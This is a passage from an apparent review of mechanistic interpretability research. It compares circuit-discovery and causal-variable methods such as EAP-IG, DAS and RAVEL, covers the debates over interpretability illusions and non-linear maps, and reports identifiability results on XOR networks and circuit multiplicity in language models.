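|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching one head at a time, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

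Matryoshka attribution and the default JuntaLearner score almost the same on faithfulness but differ on kill and net. Matryoshka attribution does best on faithfulness and JuntaLearner on kill, in each case the test that resembles the method's training. EAP-IG's results on Qwen3 show why net is useful. EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its top heads tended to be the same from task to task.

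These results support the new measures more strongly than they support the new method. Ordinary patching of single heads ignores compensation, yet it came within 0.01 of JuntaLearner's default on all three averages. The tuned version has a clearer lead, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked the settings that did best on each score, separately for each model and task. Pinning components worked well for the name movers, but pinning every eligible component during training lowered all three scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama, and none of the default settings uses pinning. Training on large sets of heads before smaller ones helped on all three models. JuntaLearner is also faster on the largest model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

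### Circuits that matter for every task

Li and Subramani examined the overlap between tasks directly. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, the multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard school science questions.

Most studies extract a single circuit from the average over many examples. Li and Subramani extracted one for each of 1,000 examples per task, made up of the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit then consists of the components that appear in at least half of these 1,000 circuits. From it they computed three quantities:

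- Reuse, their measure of consistency, is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by zeroing the task's circuit instead of a random set of the same size and mix of component types, divided by the model's normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they zero its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they zero the circuits of the other five tasks.

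A circuit can pass the necessity test and fail on specificity. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of additions right, 70% after losing a random set of components, and 10% after losing its addition circuit. Necessity is then (70 − 10) / 90, or 0.67. But if losing another task's circuit lowers addition accuracy to 11% on average, the specificity gap is only 1 point, because almost every other circuit also contains components that addition needs.

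The real results for whole components are similar. RelP (relevance patching) is a method related to EAP that calculates the gradient with modified rules. Reuse is a median over models and tasks, and the other two columns are averages.

| Circuit made of | Ranking method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
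| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. Circuits of neurons are specific, but the neurons that recur across examples make up only a small part of each example's circuit. Mean ablation gave the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG components and 36.1 for EAP-IG neurons.

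The component circuits lack specificity because they have so many components in common. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two tasks share, on average, 56% of the components that appear in either. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task share only 23%, so the choice of method changes a circuit more than the choice of task does. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appear in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text.

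Circuit size probably exaggerates the contrast between components and neurons. A circuit with 10% of the components can include nearly all the MLP blocks, because there are far fewer of them than heads. The addition circuit of Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28 MLP blocks. Zeroing that many would ruin almost any task, which leaves little room for a specificity gap. In contrast, the average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 1% of the neurons. Li and Subramani's results support this explanation. The neuron gap under EAP-IG shrinks from 29.4 to 18.1 points when circuits include the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%. With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit is specific in most models.

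However, size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and Subramani also zeroed only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. For every task except addition, this damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. For addition, it removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The random control in the necessity test has a related weakness. The circuits in Gemma 2 2B include roughly 19 to 24 of its 26 MLP blocks, which leaves too few to build a control with the same mix of components. Even a well-matched random control is easy to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and all 75 rank at the top. A circuit for an unrelated task is harder to beat, because it also contains whatever the model needs in general.

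Li and Subramani suggest that a model may reuse the same general operations for many behaviours, and that this may help it generalise. If so, overlap between the circuits for different tasks is not necessarily a fault, and the shared components deserve study in their own right. But a researcher who wants to change one behaviour without affecting others cannot rely on such a circuit to show where to intervene.

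Low reuse can also occur because different examples of a task depend on different units. Li and Subramani repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder latents as the units. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and the circuits were about as specific as those made of neurons. On the Mary-and-John task, zeroing the 256 latents in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing each sentence's own top latents instead reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the latents common to these sentences represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from one sentence to the next.

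## RAVEL and the causal-variable track: scoring methods that find concepts

Circuit scores don't measure what a circuit's components represent. Someone might claim, for example, that part of a network holds the carried digit when the network adds two numbers. To support this claim, they have to show that changing only that part affects the answer just as a different carried digit would. The causal-variable track, the second track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores methods for finding such parts.

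### Swapping one quantity

The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be using. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues chose the one taught in school, which adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if they sum to 10 or more, then adds the tens digits and the carry. The carry is a causal variable, a named quantity in the algorithm. The interpretability method must then select features of the network as candidates for holding the carry, such as two directions in the residual stream at the second number.

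The test is an interchange intervention. It is activation patching carried out twice, once in the algorithm and once in the network:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input, 17 + 25. The ones digits come to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input, 30 + 47. The ones digits come to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. Run it on 17 + 25 again with the carry set to 0. The ones digit of the answer is still 2, but the tens digit is now 3, so the algorithm outputs 32.
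4. Run the network on 17 + 25, but give the proposed features the values they take on 30 + 47.
5. Count a success if the network also outputs 32.

No ordinary calculation with these numbers gives 32. The network would answer 42 if the swap had no effect, and 77 if the swap carried over everything about the second sum.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs agree:

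$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[H_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\right]$$

*H* is the algorithm, *N* is the network, *X* is the causal variable and Π stands for the features matched to it. Each pair in the data set *D* has a base *b* and a counterfactual *c*, and the benchmark drops pairs on which the network gets either input wrong. In the addition task, two random sums have the same carry about half the time, and a swap that does nothing passes on those pairs. Mueller and colleagues therefore chose half of their pairs so that the answer has to change, which lowers the score for doing nothing to about 25%.

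### RAVEL: effect and isolation

A swap can also produce the expected answer because it replaces far more than the concept being tested. Suppose a researcher overwrites everything a model stores at the word "Paris" with what it stores at "Tokyo". The model may then continue "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but this doesn't show that the researcher has found where the model stores the continent.

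Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a data set to catch this. It covers 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations with attributes of their own. For each attribute *A*, a method proposes a feature and receives two scores:

- Cause is how often swapping the feature changes *A* to the other entity's value. With the continent feature from "Tokyo is a large city", the model should place Paris in Asia.
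- Iso is how often the other attributes survive the same swap. The model should still continue "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\right]$$

A feature that changes the continent 80% of the time and leaves the other attributes alone 60% of the time scores 70%, the average of the two. A swap with no effect scores about 50%, provided the model answers the prompts correctly, because it leaves the other attributes alone but doesn't change the continent. A swap that replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's also scores about 50%, since it changes the continent but preserves nothing else. SAEBench, a later benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses RAVEL as one of its metrics.

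A perfect score may be impossible because some attributes depend on others. A city's country determines its continent, so the test requires an internal state in which Paris is in Japan but still in Europe. If a model derives the continent from the country, no feature can change one without changing the other. Huang and colleagues accept this limit and treat a pair of attributes that can't be separated as a finding about the model.

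### How the methods choose what to swap

The simplest method swaps the whole activation vector. Every other method first divides the vector into parts and then swaps some of them:

- A learned mask works on the vector's individual entries, which this literature calls neurons. Training sets a switch for each entry that determines whether to swap it.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) redescribes the vector by the directions along which activations vary most.
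- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) redescribes it by its latents.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions by training them on interchange interventions.

For a single direction *v* of length 1, DAS swaps as follows, where *h_b* and *h_c* are the activation vectors on the base and counterfactual inputs:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + (v\cdot h_c - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

This changes only how far the vector extends along *v*. Suppose a network stores one quantity as the sum of two neurons and another as their difference. The base has neuron values (3, 1), so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. The counterfactual has (1, 1), so the sum is 2 and the difference is 0. Swapping in the counterfactual's first neuron gives (1, 1), which changes both quantities. Swapping along the direction in which both neurons rise equally gives (2, 0), so the sum changes to 2 and the difference stays at 2. DAS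 finds such directions by running many swaps and adjusting *v* until the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

Ordinary DAS trains only for effect. Huang and colleagues added a second term to the training objective that penalises changes to the other attributes, and called the result multi-task DAS. They made the same change to the learned mask. Their scores for Llama 2 7B, averaged over the types of entity, are:

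| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The first three methods score below 50%, which is what a swap with no effect would score, and the learned mask scores close to 50%. Multi-task DAS does clearly better, but it has an advantage because its training objective includes both halves of the score.

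With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training largely removed such side effects, but the pairs country and language, and latitude and longitude, remained entangled under all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried. Since these methods have different training objectives, the entanglement probably lies in the model. It also varies with depth, as Iso for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

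### Scores on the causal-variable track

Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL (the country, continent and language of cities) and added variables from addition, the two multiple-choice tasks and the Mary-and-John task. For multiple choice, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The counterfactual uses different letters and puts the correct option in a different position, so that swapping each variable should produce a different answer. If the correct option is fourth in the base and second in the counterfactual, swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model give the letter of the base's second option. Swapping in the counterfactual's letter should make the model give that letter.

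The table shows IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns are for the question about an object's colour.

| Method | Position of answer, Gemma 2 | Letter of answer, Gemma 2 | Country of city, Llama 3.1 | Carry, Gemma 2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 58 (64) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 53 (59) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
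| Mask over PCA directions | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 48 (54) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE latents | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 50 (57) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 47 (53) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the best average across layers for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and variable in the track, but it scores highest less often when methods are compared on their best layer. Swapping the whole vector transfers the answer's letter perfectly in some layer of Gemma 2, presumably because the last token's vector there holds little else that affects the answer.

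Mueller and colleagues compared SAE latents with neurons on 16 combinations, and the neurons had the higher average every time. On the best layer, the latents led in three cases, each by one point. For a city's country in Llama 3.1, the latents averaged 50%, which is what a swap with no effect would score, because half of the prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another.

The methods almost completely failed to find the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues describe the scores as chance level for Gemma 2 and as faint signs of success for Llama 3.1. They suggest the scores differ because a two-digit number is one token in Llama 3.1 but is split into digits in Gemma 2. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that no set of directions captures. IIA can't distinguish between these explanations, because a score can be low either when the proposed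 algorithm is wrong or when the method misses the variable.

The track scores the Mary-and-John task by the squared error in predicting GPT-2 Small's logit difference, rather than by IIA. Using DAS to find directions within the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads separated the repeated name from its position better than assigning each to whole heads. The error for the name was 2.08 with DAS and 2.82 with whole heads.

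### Is the comparison with DAS fair?

DAS is the only method in the track that builds its features from the proposed algorithm. Mueller and colleagues call it a skyline, a level for unsupervised methods to aim at. The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and were not trained for these tasks.

A difference in supervision can't explain the SAEs' result against neurons, because in both cases a mask trained with the same algorithm chose what to swap. The two differed only in what the mask could choose from. SAEs also reconstruct the activation vector imperfectly, and Huang and colleagues note that the resulting error makes them less faithful to the model, whereas rotating the vector and rotating it back loses nothing. This error helps explain the low score but doesn't justify discounting it, since a unit of analysis that distorts the network is worse for this purpose.

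The causal-variable track measures how well a method finds a variable the researcher already has in mind. DAS's advantage over SAEs is fair for that task, because a researcher with enough input pairs to train on has no reason to avoid supervision. But researchers can't use DAS to learn which concepts a model uses unless they name them in advance, and the track doesn't measure how well other methods do this.

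DAS also optimises nearly the same quantity that the benchmark reports. Testing on new inputs guards against directions that only fit the training pairs, but not against directions that work reliably yet have no role in the network's normal operation. Averaging over layers makes this worse because it rewards a method for success in every layer, including any where the model doesn't yet represent the variable.

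### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop's shared task had a causal-variable track too, and one team entered it with two extensions of DAS. According to Arad and colleagues, the first passes the features through tanh, a function that squashes large values. The second adds a small neural network, which lets the method combine features in more complicated ways during training. The scores for Llama 3.1 are again averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

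| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of city | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains on cities were large, about 10 points on average, while those on multiple choice were between 0 and 4 points. Using tanh did not make the carry easier to find, and the team did not enter the more flexible version for that variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may find features the model doesn't have, and ask for further checks that the model uses these features. Two lines of research explain this concern, one on swaps along directions and one on flexible maps.

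### Swaps that open an unused pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a swap can change the output as predicted without altering anything the network normally uses. Their smallest example is a network that reads a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore always *x*, carried by the third value. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

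Next, we swap along the direction in which the first two values rise equally, from an input of 5 into a base input of 1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the other input. By the DAS formula, the swap adds 2 to each of the first two values, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the third value is still 1. The first value has no effect on the output, but the swap used its difference between the two inputs to activate the second value, which is normally dormant.

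Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLP blocks. The block in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden neurons, whose values a matrix maps to 768 numbers in the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity therefore have no effect on anything later. The team used DAS on the Mary-and-John task to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched in this block, which plays little part in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and in the residual stream just after it.

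To check each direction, they removed the part of it that has no effect downstream and swapped activations along the rest. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the name mover heads don't read. If the logit difference drops by more than 100%, the model now gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

| Values swapped | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
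| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect when its ineffective part is removed, and swapping the entire block has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Overfitting doesn't explain the contrast, since the test sentences had new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They consider the residual stream safer because everything computed earlier at that word must pass through it, so none of it can bypass the swap.

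In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They see the effects as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the differences between a network's activations have no reason to avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a part that lies in those dimensions.

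As proof, they applied the check to the third hidden value in the small network, which actually carries the number. Its effective part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the check rejects the correct direction. This result depends on leaving the effective part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, so the correct direction passes. But the supposedly illusory direction has the same effective part after rescaling, so it passes too, and the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions.

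The objections to the evidence from real models are stronger. Wu and colleagues reproduced the results in GPT-2 Small, with an IIA of about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can mislead because a model can lose about half its logit difference without changing its answer, as when its probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size would together flip the answer.

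In a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, swaps in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL did flip the model's answers, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the team removed the ineffective part. However, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer and would probably fail on any other pair.

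The benchmark holds up fairly well in this dispute. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small would score badly on IIA, and the directions that flipped facts were not tested on new facts. Most of the track's methods also search the residual stream. Comparing a direction with its effective part and with the whole component is still worthwhile, because it takes little compute and IIA alone would not reveal a dormant pathway that flipped answers reliably.

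### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activation vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the method may use any reversible map: convert the vector into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert it back. They proved that some such map then aligns any network with any algorithm for its task, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

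- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every input produces a different activation vector in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

Informally, these weak assumptions are enough because the map can do the addition itself, even if the network never computes a carry. By the second assumption, the vector identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the carry and write it into one of its own coordinates. By the third assumption, some vector makes the network output 32, so after the swap the map only has to convert the altered coordinates into that vector.

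The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and finding it could require unlimited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. For the Mary-and-John task, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose one variable is the order of the names. The reversible networks reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer reversible network scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

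Sutter and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small network that decides whether two pairs of inputs match, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the variables were much harder to find in the third layer, which suggests that the network has finished using them by then. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map scored over 80% even when the network's weights were random. However, for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first input, IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their map.

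A separate problem arises even with simple maps, since several different algorithms can fit one small network perfectly.

The flexible maps had low IIA on the Mary-and-John task in one control, where the test sentences contained names absent from training. This suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in such analyses, but they offer no rule for how much flexibility to allow. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the feature linearly, and otherwise an explicit trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. Linear maps also warrant suspicion, because their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task.

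In the shared task, then, a higher IIA from a non-linear method is not by itself evidence of a better account of the model. The 10-point gain on cities could come from features that DAS missed or from the map's own computation. Some details favour the first explanation. The more flexible extension did no better than the tanh version on cities, and tanh didn't help with the carry, where a map that could construct variables should have had an effect. Arad and colleagues also state that the team used the small network only during training, so the theorem may not apply directly to the map used in the test. The obvious missing control is to train the same methods on a copy of Llama 3.1 with random weights. If they gained as much over DAS there, the improvement would not be evidence of how Llama 3.1 stores facts about cities.

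## XOR networks: many explanations pass the same test

Sutter and colleagues needed flexible maps to make every algorithm fit every network. Stricter tests on much simpler networks can also let many explanations pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and count how many passed.

Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations of a network are identifiable. A statistical model is identifiable if the data, given the model's assumptions, allow only one setting of its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standard. They count two explanations as incompatible if they attribute different algorithms to the network, or if they place the same algorithm in different neurons.

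### Two search strategies

One strategy finds the "where" before the "what". Researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did, and then work out what its parts compute. The test for the circuit *S* is its circuit error, the share of inputs on which it and the full network *N* give different answers:

$$\text{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[S(x) = N(x)\right]$$

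The test for the interpretation is whether it is a consistent mapping. A mapping *τ* translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, for example "above 0.3 means true". Suppose that neurons with activations *h* feed into neuron *j*. One can let the network compute the activation of *j* and then translate it, or translate *h* first and let the algorithm *A* compute the value. The mapping is consistent if both routes always give the same result:

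$$\tau_j\big(N_j(h)\big) = A_j\big(\tau(h)\big)$$

In the other strategy, which goes from the "what" to the "where", researchers propose an algorithm and then search for the neurons that hold its variables, much as DAS searches for directions. A placement of the variables is perfect if its IIA is 100%.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and searched for ways to read the circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also tried to map two candidate algorithms onto the full network.

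| What they counted | Number with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit (average) | 535.8 |
| Consistent interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Placements of the two algorithms (minimal ones only) | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect placements, so the second strategy settled neither the algorithm nor its location.

A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 for one of its circuits, with the boundary each uses to turn an activation into 0 or 1. One neuron in the first hidden layer has three levels of activation, and its meaning depends on where the boundary falls:

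| Inputs | Activation | Boundary at 0.321 | Boundary at −0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | high | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | middle | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | low | 0 | 0 |

The neuron means "neither input is 1" with the higher boundary and "the inputs are not both 1" with the lower one. Another neuron in the same layer has the same ambiguity. Some interpretations assign "neither" to the first neuron and "not both" to the second, and others do the reverse. Either way, the later neurons can compute XOR, which is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. Both kinds of interpretation fit every activation the inputs produce, but they give each neuron a different meaning.

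Some of the other differences are trivial. Two of the 24 interpretations differ only in how the output neuron would treat a pair of values that no input produces. Four of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried fit this network, in 12 placements, but these are two formulas, each written in two equivalent ways ("not both, and not neither" means the same as "not both-or-neither"), and one of the two only adds a redundant check to the other. Removing the duplicates leaves six placements. The totals therefore exaggerate the number of distinct explanations, but the network is still ambiguous, since either of two neurons can hold "at least one input is 1".

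### Size and training

Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. A wider network has far more candidates to test, so the higher counts don't show that a larger share of candidates passes.

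Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. Networks trained on more logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to four gates, after which the number did not change significantly. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which perform many tasks with the same components, are less ambiguous than their size suggests.

Other changes to training helped little. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a very low loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of placements for each. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

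The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Attaching any of them to the intact earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the whole network. But this is weak evidence about large networks, because those last layers had only three neurons each.

### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can look for pairs that differ. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained masks to find circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. They found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit favoured the right name every time, yet the two shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of all the edges that appear in either. Across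 20 runs, 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

The two circuits are probably not independent mechanisms. Deleting either one from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, near chance, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. The standard is also lenient, since the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues used another mask method and required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between runs was 34%, compared with 6% when they trained only for the task. They attribute the extra agreement to edges that serve the model's general output rather than the task.

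*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) limited its search to groups of 12 neurons, so it could test all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" often made the model prefer "Simba". In some of the cases where copying the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3 1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma 3 1B.

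The neurons' effects roughly add up, so a strong enough group can split into two halves that each push the model past the threshold. Such a split doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms. Additive effects would also explain why these pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the results.

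### Do different circuits do the same computation?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this directly by changing the inputs while keeping the task fixed. The task is to continue a repeated sequence of words. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should predict "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

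Depending on the model, two circuits from the same band shared 39% to 80% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 37% to 76%. Word frequency changed the overlap by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Most of the variation appeared when the researchers repeated the extraction with new words from the same band.

To see whether the differences mattered, they started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. For Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the other conditions, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Across all five models, between 81% and 97% carried over. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models.

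Such a test could be unable to detect different mechanisms. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the network should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In all six, the same procedure found different circuits, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

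They also swapped the whole residual stream at the last word between inputs from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in input at least 94% of the time, as it did for swaps within a band. The swap worked best near the end of the network, where the vector may hold little more than the answer. The result therefore shows that the models store the answer in the same form across bands, but not that they compute it in the same way.

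Circuits for subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94% to 99% of the benefit carrying over between bands. The study did not test for differences at the level of word positions or of features within a component, and its transfer test could miss advantages of 1 or 2 points.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found less agreement among circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. Circuits extracted under different published settings shared a median of 4% of their edges, and their functional agreement was hardly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is full agreement). However, a third of these circuits had only ten edges, and many of those small circuits may reproduce little of the behaviour. The Pythia circuits came from one method with fixed settings, and nearly all retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. So different edges are poor evidence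 of different mechanisms when both circuits do the task well under the same test, but circuits from different methods are not guaranteed to be equivalent.

### Is the smallest circuit the right one?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a toy network to show that preferring the smallest circuit may not be enough to choose between explanations. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both reproduce the network perfectly, and they are the same size. Even when sizes differ, Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

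A circuit's size also depends on the units it is made of. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares two kinds of circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. One kind is made of MLP neuron activations, and the other is made of entries in the MLP block's output vector, each of which is a mixture of those activations. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. The suggested reason is that the block's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons a more natural unit than the mixed outputs.

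About 200 neurons, ranked using RelP, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents needed about as many units, which is evidence against the common belief that neurons are too dense for small circuits. But there is no way to convert between neurons and attention heads, so comparing these 200 neurons with the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit can't show which explanation is simpler. A circuit of 200 neurons is also hard for a person to follow. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same researchers found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 by hand for their explanation.

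Researchers can even make the circuit smaller by training the model further. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked edges and trained a small set of added weights so that the remaining edges reproduced the original model's outputs. The procedure undid any cut that reduced performance on the task or on general language modelling too much.

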